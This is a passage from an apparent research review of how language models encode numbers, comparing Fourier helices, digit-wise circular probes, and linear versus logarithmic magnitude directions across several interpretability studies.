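where $L$ is the length of the line's column and $r_T$ the radius of the circle of period $T$. If the line were missing ($L = 0$), the distance would shrink again once $\delta$ passed 50, and 0 and 99 would be close neighbours. In GPT-J the distances keep growing across the whole range, though more slowly than in proportion to $\delta$. So some part of the representation does not return to its starting point at 100. It could be a line, or an arc of a much longer wave, which would look almost the same over a hundred numbers.

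The line matters little for addition in this range. Adding it to the circles raises the gain only from 6.83 to 7.21, because the period-100 circle already gives every number its own position. In Pythia-6.9B, the best helix with a single circle had period 100, and the best larger helices added periods 10, 5 and 2, in that order. The experiment compared only combinations of four chosen periods, so it supports a period of roughly 100 more than it supports exactly 100.

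### A newer model that relies less on the waves

A helix fit assumes a form and then tests whether that form matters. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach with Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images. They searched for the directions that control the answer, then measured how periodic those directions are.

They worked at layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. They froze the model and trained a set of directions so that swapping the stream's coordinates along them between two problems would also swap the answers. They chose 22 directions, the smallest number they tested that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32. After a swap, the model wrote the other problem's complete answer in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, depending on the type of problem.

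Juan and colleagues then ordered the directions by how closely they aligned with Fourier waves. In Gemma, the 11 closest recovered about 23% of the full effect and the other 11 about 7%, so most of the effect appeared only when both halves changed together. In Llama 3.1-8B, the 11 closest recovered about 84%, and the remaining five did little by themselves. When the researchers pushed the residual stream along the waves towards a chosen answer, that answer became Llama's top prediction in 52% of cases. In Gemma it did so in about 5% of cases, which is close to chance.

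Gemma's vectors still contain periodic components. From about layer 35, the results of sums are arranged in a circle by last digit. Judging by the spectrum alone, Gemma would therefore have seemed to work much like Llama.

Even in Llama, the 11 directions closest to the waves align with them only loosely, at 13.1% on a scale where 100% is a perfect match (2.6% in Gemma). *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering the Fourier features of Llama 3.1-8B at layer 18 required a scaling factor of 10, and suggests that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

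Juan and colleagues attribute the contrast to modern multimodal models, which they think spread numerical information over more directions. Two models can't establish this, because Gemma and Llama differ in many ways. One plausible cause of the contrast is the tokenizer. At the last position before the answer, Llama must choose a whole number, whereas Gemma writes digit by digit and must choose only the first digit. When the researchers removed the directions that the output matrix uses to distinguish the ten digits, the swaps almost never worked. These directions need not follow waves over the numbers 0 to 99. The experiment also examined the answer just before the model writes it, whereas the main helix fit concerns an addend that the model has just read, so the result does not rule out a causal helix at Gemma's earlier positions.

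### Text, images, addition and subtraction

Gemma can compute 52 from the text "17 + 35" or from an image of "91 − 39". Juan and colleagues trained separate directions for text addition, text subtraction, image addition and image subtraction, and tested each set on the other three tasks. They scaled the transfer scores so that random directions get 0% and directions trained on the target task get 100%.

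Within the same medium, directions learned for one operation worked well for the other, at 77.3% on average. When the operation stayed the same but the directions were transferred between text and images, the average was only 53.2%. A single rotation and a single change of scale together raised this to 91.4%, while rotation alone gave 71.8% and scaling alone gave almost nothing. So the model arranges numbers in nearly the same pattern for text and images, but along different directions, and the distances between numbers in images are only about 0.65 times as long as in text. The Fourier waves for text and images hardly overlap.

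This shared pattern might only reflect the digit the model is about to write. To check, Juan and colleagues split each set into nine directions that the output matrix uses to choose between digits and 13 that have no direct effect on that choice. They matched the patterns between tasks using only those 13 directions, then looked up numbers they had left out of the matching. They found the right number among 20 candidates in 75.5% of cases, against 38.3% with random directions of the same kind.

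The 13 directions affect the digit after the one the model is about to write. When the researchers took the nine digit directions from a problem with the answer 52 and the other 13 from one with the answer 57, the model still wrote 5 first. In 77.6% of such cases, its top prediction for the next digit was then the second digit of the answer that supplied the 13 directions. Gemma thus represents more of the answer than the digit it is about to write. Ministral-3-14B, a second multimodal model, showed the same pattern.

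### Is a helix the right shape?

The comparisons so far compare the helix with principal components and polynomials. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the helix against other curved shapes in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They examined 108 quantities that occur in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as operands, digits, carries and sums. For each quantity, they found the directions that separate its values at the "=" token, at five layers, and tested which of six shapes best describes the vectors there.

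Each shape's score was its marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed vectors under that shape, averaged over all the ways of placing it in the space. Averaging lowers the score of a flexible shape because many of its placements fit badly, so a shape with more terms doesn't win automatically. The baseline was a cubic curve without waves.

A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius grows or shrinks steadily with the number, scored highest in 1,208 of 1,457 cases. A torus, which combines two circles of different periods, scored highest in 230, and the plain helix in two. In all 338 comparisons that met the strictest standard, either the ribbon or the torus scored highest. In addition problems, the ribbon scored highest for the first operand and the sum in all three models, while the torus did well for quantities that repeat every ten, such as the last digit of the answer.

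This result is a smaller correction to the generalized helix than it first appears, because the comparison included a plain helix with a line and one circle, but not the full formula with four circles. The torus has the same terms as a circles-only fit with two periods. A ribbon might fit better because the radius really changes, or because one circle is too few and the extra terms capture some of what a second circle would explain. Kumar and colleagues regard their result as a refinement of the helix.

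They also tested whether the model uses the shapes. Replacing the model's activations with their average along all the directions that separate a quantity's values lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. Doing this only along the directions that the winning shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This share ranged from 69% in GPT-J to 42% in Llama 3.1-8B. They also measured the effect on the logits and subtracted the effect of altering equally many random directions, a control that the original helix ablation lacked. By this measure, 46% of the cases for the six main quantities of each task passed the threshold for an effect on the answer.

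A final test checks whether a shape belongs to the number itself or to a related quantity. The last digit of 37 is 7, so a circle in the vectors for 37 could come from a separate representation of that digit. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities (for an operand, its tens and units digits) and fitted the shape again. They credited the shape to the quantity itself only if its advantage over the cubic baseline grew. By this rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes derived from related quantities. The rule is strict, because a shape counts as derived if its advantage shrinks even slightly, even if it still beats the baseline. The rule would also always count the vector for 37 as derived if that vector were just the sum of a vector for the 3 and a vector for the 7. For the operands, the advantage grew in 25 of 124 cases, and in 17 of these the shape also met the strictest standard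 of evidence and affected the model's answer.

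## Do models store a number digit by digit?

A model might represent 37 much as we write it, with one part of the vector for a 3 in the tens place, another for a 7 in the units place, and no part for 37 as a whole. Levy and Geva (2025) argue for this view in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, starting from the mistakes that models make.

### Wrong by a digit

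Levy and Geva report that when a model gets a sum like 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model stored the total as a position on a line and noise shifted that position, near misses like 834 would be the common errors.

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Llama writes each of these answers as a single token, so the errors did not come from writing one digit after another. GPT-4o rarely failed on short sums, so they tested it on longer ones and found the same pattern.

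When Llama added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit of the answer. This is limited evidence that the model stores numbers digit by digit, because an answer that is off by one also differs in a single digit nine times out of ten. Stronger evidence is that the wrong digit was often not the units digit.

Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. Llama chose wrongly for 8% of the pairs that differed in the hundreds digit, compared with 3% when the tens differed and 6% when the units did. If it compared numbers by their positions on a noisy line, it should rarely have missed a difference in the hundreds.

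These errors are evidence against models storing a number as a position on a single noisy line. They are weaker evidence that models store each digit separately, because a generalized helix would produce similar errors. The helix's circles of period 2, 5 and 10 fix the last digit, so noise on the period-100 circle alone would leave that digit correct but shift the answer by 10 or 20. A dropped carry would also make the answer wrong by exactly 10 or 100, however the model represents numbers.

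The two accounts imply different errors when a digit passes 9. Suppose the right answer is 793 and the tens component slips forward by one step. On a digit circle, 9 is next to 0, so the answer becomes 703. On a period-100 circle, the last two digits also become 03, but the number closest to 793 with that ending is 803. Levy and Geva don't analyse such cases separately.

### One probe for each digit

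To look for digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each decimal place. The probe is a linear map $P_i$ from the residual stream $h$ to a point in a plane, fitted to minimise

$$\sum \left\| P_i h - \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{10}\right) \right\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the digit in place $i$. A 3 should land at 108 degrees and a 7 at 252. To read a digit from a new vector, one takes the angle of $P_i h$ and finds the nearest multiple of 36 degrees. For 375, three probes should return 3, 7 and 5.

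Levy and Geva gave the models the numbers up to 2,000, each as a separate input, and the probes read the vector at the number's last token. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. They compared Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B, which reads every digit as a separate token. A digit code would be unsurprising in Mistral because it receives numbers as digits, but Llama receives 375 as one token that doesn't show the separate digits.

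They repeated the procedure in other bases. In base 5, for example, 37 is written 122, and each probe fits a circle of five points. In base 2000 the whole number is a single digit, so that probe looks for the complete value on one large circle. A number counts as correct only if every digit is right. The table shows some of the results, as the average over layers from the third onwards and for the best single layer:

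| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| 1000 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| 2000 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The scoring rule puts small bases at a disadvantage, since a number near 2,000 has eleven binary digits and one wrong digit makes the whole number count as wrong. Base 9 is a fairer comparison with base 10 because both need four digits for numbers of this size, and the base 9 probes still fail almost completely.

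Levy and Geva do not give accuracy by digit place, so we can't tell from their results whether the hundreds are harder to read than the units. If the four decimal probes for Llama made independent errors equally often, each would be right about 98% of the time. Accuracy is low in the first three layers and then rises. Levy and Geva attribute the low early accuracy to numbers split into several tokens, because the model must first gather the earlier digits into the last token's vector.

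Levy and Geva's probes, trained only on numerals, also worked to some extent on numbers written as words. For "zero" to "fifty" in Llama, they were right for 68.6% of the words at layer 14, the best layer, so the digit information does not depend entirely on the written characters. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that in Gemma, which reads numbers one digit at a time, the vectors form clusters by digit, and in deeper layers the clusters form a circle.

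### Changing one digit

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Levy and Geva also changed the digits encoded in the model's vectors. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it answers with 375. At layer 3, they flipped the sign of the part of the number's vector that lies along a probe's two directions. This moves the point half a turn around the circle and should change the digit by 5. With the tens probe, the 7 should become a 2, making the answer 325.

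They tried this with every number from 0 to 999 and every digit place:

| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to the intended number |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An answer counts as close if it misses by no more than about one step in the changed digit, so the column is hard to compare across rows. One step in the hundreds digit is 100, and up to a fifth of all numbers below 1,000 are about that close to the target. One step in the units digit is only 1, so 50% is far above chance there.

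*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu et al., 2025) changed models' outputs by adding a vector to the internal state. For comparison, Levy and Geva adapted this linear method to target a specific number. It produced that exact number less than 1% of the time, while choosing a random number token would succeed 0.1% of the time.

The digit directions affect the answer, but the intervention is crude. Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which Llama still answered with a number. At least 85% of the answers were not the intended number, and the paper doesn't break these down by which digits changed, so the size of the side effects on the other digits is unknown. The task also requires only copying, with no real addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the causal evidence in this work as limited. Levy and Geva suggest that Llama may hold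 a second representation of the number, or that some information had already left the number's position before layer 3.

### A digit circle or a circle of period 100?

Researchers often treat digit circles and Fourier features as the same finding. Fu and colleagues cite Levy and Geva together with work on Fourier components. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, does the same. The post places 17 at position 17 on a circle of period 100.

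A circle for the units digit is the same as a circle of period 10, because the angle on both depends only on the last digit. A circle for the tens digit differs from a circle of period 100. On the tens-digit circle, all numbers from 30 to 39 sit at 108 degrees, and 40 jumps to 144. On the period-100 circle, each increase of 1 adds 3.6 degrees, so 37 sits at 133.2 degrees and the step from 39 to 40 is the same size as every other step.

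The circular probe cannot easily tell these apart, because a linear map can rotate a circle. Suppose a model had only the period-100 circle. The best-fitting probe for the tens digit would turn it back by 16.2 degrees, which centres each group of ten on its digit's angle:

| Number | Angle on the tens-digit circle | Angle on the period-100 circle | After turning back 16.2° | Nearest tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
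| 30 | 108° | 108° | 91.8° | 3 |
| 37 | 108° | 133.2° | 117° | 3 |
| 39 | 108° | 140.4° | 124.2° | 3 |
| 40 | 144° | 144° | 127.8° | 4 |

Without noise, this probe would get the tens digit of every number right, even though the model does not store a tens digit as such. An ideal tens-digit circle is close to a wave of period 100, with 96.8% of its Fourier power at that period and most of the rest at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1. A hundreds-digit circle is similarly close to a wave of period 1000.

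On a period-100 circle, noise should make a tens probe err mostly on numbers ending in 9 and 0, because they lie closest to the boundaries between tens digits. After the rotation, for example, 39 and 40 are each only 1.8 degrees from the boundary between 3 and 4. On a true digit circle, the last digit should not affect the error rate. Levy and Geva do not report the probe's errors by last digit. They do plot the average vector for each tens digit in Llama's layer 5, and the ten averages form a circle, but averaging over a group such as 30 to 39 removes the variation within the group that would reveal a period-100 wave.

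The intervention also can't distinguish a tens digit from a period-100 wave. A half turn on a period-100 circle adds 50 to the last two digits, so 75 becomes 25 and both accounts predict that 375 becomes 325. A better test would replace the tens component in the vector for 40 with the one from 39. If the component is a digit, the answer should fall to 30. If it is a period-100 wave, the swap rotates it by 3.6 degrees, and the answer should stay 40.

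The base-5 results are the best evidence in these data that Llama and Mistral hold more than separate decimal digits. In base 5, 32 is 112 and 37 is 122, so the middle digit depends on both the tens digit and whether the units digit is at least 5. If the vector for a number were the sum of one vector per decimal digit, the units digit could only shift the probe's output by a fixed amount, not rotate it by 72 degrees from wherever the tens digit had put it. The best linear probe would then place 32 and 37 at the same point, halfway between the points for 1 and 2, and get the middle digit right about half the time. Its score for whole numbers could not exceed about 50%, yet Llama averages 67% and Mistral 72%. Their vectors must therefore contain something that depends on tens and units jointly. A wave of period 25 could supply this digit, but Levy and Geva's data cannot show whether the models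 use one.

### What a digit code gains and what it loses

Levy and Geva suggest that digits protect a number against noise. If a model held 120 as a position on a line, a 1% error could turn it into 121. A 1% error in a digit is too small to change it, and the model could recover the exact value by moving each digit to its nearest valid position. Three circles of ten points, one for each digit, can distinguish 1,000 numbers with 36 degrees between neighbours, whereas one circle of 1,000 points leaves only 0.36 degrees.

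Circles of different periods share much of this protection, since numbers with the same last digit are at least 36 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, the same as the gap between neighbouring digits on the period-10 circle. The remaining advantage of a digit code is that a later layer can read the tens digit without knowing the units, which is useful when a model has to write its answer one digit at a time. Tracking digits is also useful for processing text in many ways, which Levy and Geva think is why the base is 10.

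A drawback of storing numbers digit by digit is that numbers close in value can be far apart in the representation. If all three digit circles have the same size, the step from 399 to 400 changes every digit, and the squared distance is three times that from 399 to 499. The digits 9 and 0 are also neighbours, so 0 is closer to 900 than to 500. To compare two numbers, a model would have to compare the hundreds first and use the lower places only if the hundreds are equal. Equally large circles with periods 10, 100 and 1000 are only a little better, since they put 399 about as close to 499 as to 400. Closeness in value has more effect on distance when the long-period circles are larger, as in GPT-J, or when the representation also includes a line.

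### The case for one code for the whole value

Levy and Geva's base-1000 and base-2000 probes failed, which they take as evidence that the value as a whole is not available precisely enough for arithmetic. The comparison with decimal probes is uneven, because the base-2000 probe must find an angle to within 0.09 degrees, while a decimal probe only has to be within 18 degrees. With random errors of about 5 degrees, the decimal probe would almost never miss, and the base-2000 probe would be right about once in 70 attempts.

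Kadlčík and colleagues and Štefánik and colleagues trained sinusoidal probes that recover a number's value in most cases, and both studies included Llama 3 models. So it is no longer true that probes can find the digits but not the number. Models may still have digit circles, because the digits together determine the number, and a repeating digit pattern is a sum of waves.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measures how well different properties of numbers explain the distances between their vectors. The logarithm of the number accounts for 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, and the number of digits accounts for 8% to 15%. This suggests the vectors are organised mainly by size. However, the number of digits distinguishes 99 from 100 but not 37 from 47, so the 8% to 15% does not measure digit circles.

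In a control by Kumar and colleagues, removing the digit directions seldom strengthened an operand's curved shape, which seems to favour digit-by-digit storage. But the averages for the ten tens digits lie in the same plane as a period-100 circle, so removing them would remove such a circle too.

Levy and Geva allow that a model may represent a number in several redundant ways, not only by its digits. Research on people gives a precedent for this. Cacioli cites a 1990 study by Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler that found effects of both the whole value and its digits when people process multi-digit numbers, and a 2001 study by Nuerk, Weger and Willmes in which people processed tens and units separately.

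## Is a number's size stored on a linear or a logarithmic scale?

Digits and circles let a model distinguish 399 from 400, but they are a poor measure of how close the two numbers are. A model could store size more simply with a magnitude direction, a direction in its vector space along which larger numbers always lie further out. If $v$ is this direction and $h(n)$ is the vector for the number $n$, the position of $n$ is $v \cdot h(n)$. Several studies have found directions like this, and in most of them the positions get closer together as numbers grow. It is less clear whether these directions track size itself, and whether models use them.

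### How far apart are 1, 10 and 100?

A monotone encoding preserves the order of numbers but not necessarily the distances between them. In a linear encoding, equal differences take up equal distances, so the step from 10 to 100 is ten times as long as the step from 1 to 10. In a logarithmic encoding, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the two steps have the same length. A power-law encoding places $n$ at $n^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so the step from 10 to 100 is $10^\beta$ times as long as the step from 1 to 10. Its spacing is between linear and logarithmic, and approaches logarithmic as $\beta$ approaches 0.

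| Encoding | Position of $n$ | Distance from 1 to 10 | Distance from 10 to 100 | Ratio of the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $n$ | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| Square root | $n^{0.5}$ | 2.16 | 6.84 | 3.16 |
| Logarithmic | $\log_{10} n$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sub-logarithmic | $-n^{-0.1}$ | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

Over a short range, the linear and logarithmic scales look almost alike. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 46 to 47 is only about a fifth shorter than the step from 37 to 38, a difference that a little noise would hide. But the step from 1 to 2 is 26 times as long as the step from 37 to 38, so researchers need to test a wide range of numbers to tell the scales apart.

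A model with thousands of dimensions could also hold both scales, with numbers evenly spaced along one direction and compressed along another.

### What linear probes recover

Zhu et al. looked for magnitude directions in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which all tokenize each digit separately. They wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. They fitted a linear probe at every layer to predict a number from the vector at its last digit.

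In their title, the claim that models encode numbers "linearly" means only that a linear map can read the value. The probes predict $\log_2 n$ instead of $n$, because the numbers range so widely that fitting them directly would be unstable. The result therefore supports a direction with logarithmic spacing. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did no better than linear ones. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, one linear probe for $\log_2 n$ can cover both decimals and scientific notation, though it fits numbers from real scientific papers much less well.

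The probe predictions in Zhu et al. correlated highly with the true logarithms at every layer, but at every layer fewer than half of them were within 1% of the true number. Both can be true because an error of 1% is only 0.014 units of $\log_2 n$, while numbers from 10 to 10 billion span about 30 units. If the errors were normally distributed, a probe would have to explain more than 99.999% of the variation in $\log_2 n$ to come within 1% half the time.

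The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of digits alone explains about 99% of the variation in $\log_2 n$ when there are equally many numbers of each length from 2 to 10 digits. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe relied largely on length and predicted similar values for numbers with the same number of digits. By layer 10 its predictions followed the actual values closely, and by layer 30 they had become noisy again. As a control, Zhu et al. trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the real operand. These consistently did worse than the probes for the operands, so the vectors contain more information than the length.

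To test whether the direction affects the output, they gave Mistral-7B addition problems with four-digit numbers and pushed its vectors along the probe's direction for the answer. Pushing at layers 14 to 19 made the model's answer larger by any amount in 73% of 1,000 cases. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515, which is a digit longer, so a direction that tracks only the number of digits could have had the same effect.

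Another of their experiments suggests that Mistral adds using the operands' digits and makes little use of their readable magnitude. They gave it 5678 + 1234 and, at layer 8, replaced the vector at the digit "8" with the vector from the last digit of 9999. A probe can read the whole value 9999 from that vector, but the model answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234. Replacing the vector at the "5" likewise changed only the thousands digit.

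### Spacing that shrinks as numbers grow

A probe for $\log_2 n$ can only show how well a logarithm fits. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing without assuming its form. They took groups of consecutive numbers around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and put each number into a copying prompt such as "12=12, 105=105, 8=8, 97=". They recorded the vector at the last equals sign and kept only the numbers the model copied correctly.

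They used two methods to place the numbers on a line. Principal component analysis doesn't use the numbers' values. Partial least squares is supervised and finds the direction whose positions vary most closely with a target, here the number itself. They then measured the ratio of each step between group averages to the previous step. This scaling index corresponds to the last column of the table above, so it is 10 for linear spacing and 1 for logarithmic spacing.

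They also ran a control with random strings of letters that had the same lengths in tokens as the numbers. The table below gives the results for each model at the layer where the method explained the most variation. Order is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the positions keep the numbers (or the letter strings, sorted mainly by length) in perfect order.

| Model | Order, principal component | Scaling index, principal component | Scaling index, partial least squares | Order for letter strings, principal component |
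|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.57 |

Along the principal component, every index is far closer to 1 than to 10, though the value for Llama-3.1-8B means little because its component barely keeps the numbers in order. The supervised direction, found with partial least squares, also has an index below 5 in five of the six models. The exception is Mistral, whose index has a standard deviation of more than 8. Partial least squares therefore mostly finds compression too, even though its target pulls it towards even spacing. AlQuabeh and colleagues understate this result when they conclude that only principal component analysis reveals the compression.

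The control weakens the evidence that size is stored on a logarithmic scale. In Pythia and Mistral, the first component ordered letter strings, which have no numerical value, nearly as well as it ordered numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues note that this component captures less of the spread for letters (16% to 24%) than for numbers (31% to 60%). But digit count and logarithm are almost indistinguishable in their number groups. The average number of digits is 1.55 in the group around 10, 2.53 around 100 and 3.53 around 1,000, so a direction that tracked only digit count would have nearly equal steps and a scaling index of almost exactly 1.

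### A test from the study of perception

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two weights is proportional to how heavy they are. A logarithmic scale with uniform noise would produce this law, because pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally far apart on it. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* uses methods from psychophysics to test whether language models have such a scale.

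The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the base version of Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct included for comparison. The inputs were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity". Averaging each number's vectors over the five sentences gives one vector per number, and therefore a distance for each of the 325 pairs of numbers. Representational similarity analysis then compares these distances with those that a linear, logarithmic or power-law scale would produce.

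In the second half of the layers, the logarithmic scale always fitted better than the linear one. At the best layers of Llama, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances between numbers, against 14% to 32% for the linear scale. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of about 0.01, which makes the distance from 10 to 100 only about 2% longer than that from 1 to 10. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in Qwen, but it explained no more than 54% of the variation at most of the layers tested.

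The paper uses this result to settle a disagreement between AlQuabeh and colleagues, who found compression, and Zhu et al., whom it describes as favouring a linear scale. It proposes that the code is logarithmic overall but close to linear over short ranges, which is why linear probes succeed on it. The point about short ranges is correct, but there was little disagreement to settle, because the probes of Zhu et al. predicted logarithms across nine digit lengths.

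The paper also reports no sign of periodic encoding, but the plan was to look for one only if the three scales fitted badly, and they never did. Periods would have been hard to see anyway, because 16 of the 26 chosen numbers are multiples of 10, which share a single point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The result is therefore compatible with the Fourier features described earlier.

The causal tests are much less conclusive than the geometric evidence. The magnitude direction came from a linear probe trained to predict the logarithm from the vectors of only 26 numbers. Each vector has 4,096 coordinates, so the data would have fitted many other directions equally well. The preregistered test moved the models' vectors along this direction while they judged which of two numerals was larger. It failed because the models already answered 97.6% and 99.4% of these questions correctly, which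 left little room for the shifts to change the results.

An exploratory test used harder questions, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, and Llama answered 78.6% of them correctly. At layer 5, moving the vectors along the magnitude direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as moving them along a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithm fitted best, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction, though the paper reports it as 0.1 points in a table and 1.1 points in the text. In Mistral, the effect also fell, from 1.1 points at layer 13 to 0.1 points at layer 22. Later layers might still use size in a way that moving the vectors along one direction doesn't reveal.

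The geometry does not predict how the models compare numbers. On the harder questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when one quantity was 5% larger than the other to 89.2% when it was three times as large, and accuracy tracked the ratio between the quantities better than the difference. Mistral has the same logarithmic geometry, but its accuracy tracked the difference.

### Could something else look like a logarithm?

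Digit count is the most obvious alternative explanation. Llama reads 25 of the 26 numbers as single tokens, so digit count can't act through the number of tokens, but Llama may still have learned how many digits each token contains. Among the 26 numbers, digit count accounts for about 86% of the variation in $\log n$. In the paper's analysis, size explains far more of the variation in distance than digit count does, but because the two overlap so much, only differences among numbers of the same length can separate them.

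A code for individual digits could also partly imitate a logarithm, because numbers of very different size usually have different digits and lengths. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested this using models' behaviour instead of their internal vectors. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then compared the ratings with the distance between the numbers' logarithms and with edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one numeral into the other (1 for 100 and 200).

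On average, logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. Replacing the logarithm with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57%. The models therefore combine logarithmic distance with digit comparison, and the logarithmic effect isn't just a by-product of comparing digits. The share explained by edit distance alone rose to 31% when the prompt presented the numbers as strings and fell to 16% when it presented them as integers.

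Frequency is harder to rule out. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* counts about 6 million whole numbers in 500,000 web documents and finds that the frequency of $n$ falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$, so log frequency falls roughly linearly with $\log n$. A direction that tracked only a token's log frequency would therefore space numbers logarithmically, even if the model did not represent their size.

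As a control, the paper uses 26 nouns matched to the numbers by how probable they are. The distances between the nouns correlated with differences in meaning (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) and only weakly with differences in frequency (0.04 to 0.17). So frequency doesn't determine how every set of words is arranged, but it might still affect the arrangement of numbers, which differ in fewer ways than nouns do. A sharper test would use numbers of nearly equal size but different frequency, such as 97 and 100. However, the paper's only numbers above 9 are 15 and round numbers.

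A number's frequency does affect its vector. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the same data to measure how much each number's vector varies across the five sentences. This variation correlated at about 0.84 with the logarithm of the number's frequency, perhaps because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. It also shrank as numbers grew, falling roughly as $n^{-0.19}$ along the main magnitude axis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which would make the variation at 1,000 about a quarter of that at 1.

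Cacioli contrasts this with people and animals, whose estimates become noisier in proportion to size, and concludes that models share the geometry of biological number sense without its noise. The contrast is less clear because Weber's law follows either from a linear scale whose noise grows with size or from a logarithmic scale whose noise stays constant. Across all dimensions of the vectors, the spread was nearly constant, with exponents between −0.03 and −0.05, which is consistent with the logarithmic explanation. Variation across five fixed sentences is also only a stand-in for noise, as Cacioli acknowledges.

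### When does size form a single line?

The studies above mostly used short, fixed prompts. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) used numbers from ordinary web text and found that their representations did not form a single line. It compared numeric magnitude with other ordered quantities, including bracket nesting depth and a token's table column, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Bassi and Tomar averaged the vectors for each value of a quantity, then counted how many principal components it took to cover 90% of the spread among the averages.

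Bracket depth and table column needed one component, so their averages lie close to a line or a gentle curve. Numeric magnitude needed four or five, and the numbers showed no clear order along them. Linear probes could still partly recover magnitude, with test $R^2$ between 0.54 and 0.69 at the best layer. For the two Gemma models, Bassi and Tomar also used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a sum of features of which only a few are active at once. None of the 20 features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it at any layer tested.

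They suggest that a clean curve appears when a model can read the quantity from the token itself, whereas a number's magnitude depends on context. Their own examples don't fit this explanation well, since finding a bracket's depth or a table column requires counting earlier tokens. Tokenization may matter more. These models read numbers digit by digit, and at the "3" of 374 a model cannot yet determine that the number has three digits. If any of the averaged vectors came from a digit before the last, they would blur the line. The labels are also coarse, since every number from 10 to 99 counts as the same magnitude. The result mostly limits the logarithmic account to the conditions in which it was tested, rather than refuting it.

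The spacing can also change with the task. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. They placed each number in sentences about quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, arithmetic, order, and properties such as being odd. They report detailed results for BERT and the mathematical Qwen. In both models, numbers further apart in value had less similar vectors in almost every task.

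If the scale is compressed, two large numbers should be more alike than two small numbers the same distance apart, so 8 and 9 should be closer than 1 and 2. Psychologists call this the size effect. BERT showed it across tasks. The mathematical Qwen showed it in sentences about larger numbers and about the number that comes next, but not in sentences about smaller numbers or the number that comes before. Its scale for single digits is therefore not equally compressed in all of these sentences.

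Each task also seems to have its own directions. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the spread in another, but the arrangement of the nine numbers stayed nearly the same across tasks. After shifting, rotating and rescaling one task's arrangement to match another's, Hu and colleagues found an average mismatch of 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. So a magnitude direction found with one kind of sentence may fail in another, even if both contain a similar number line.

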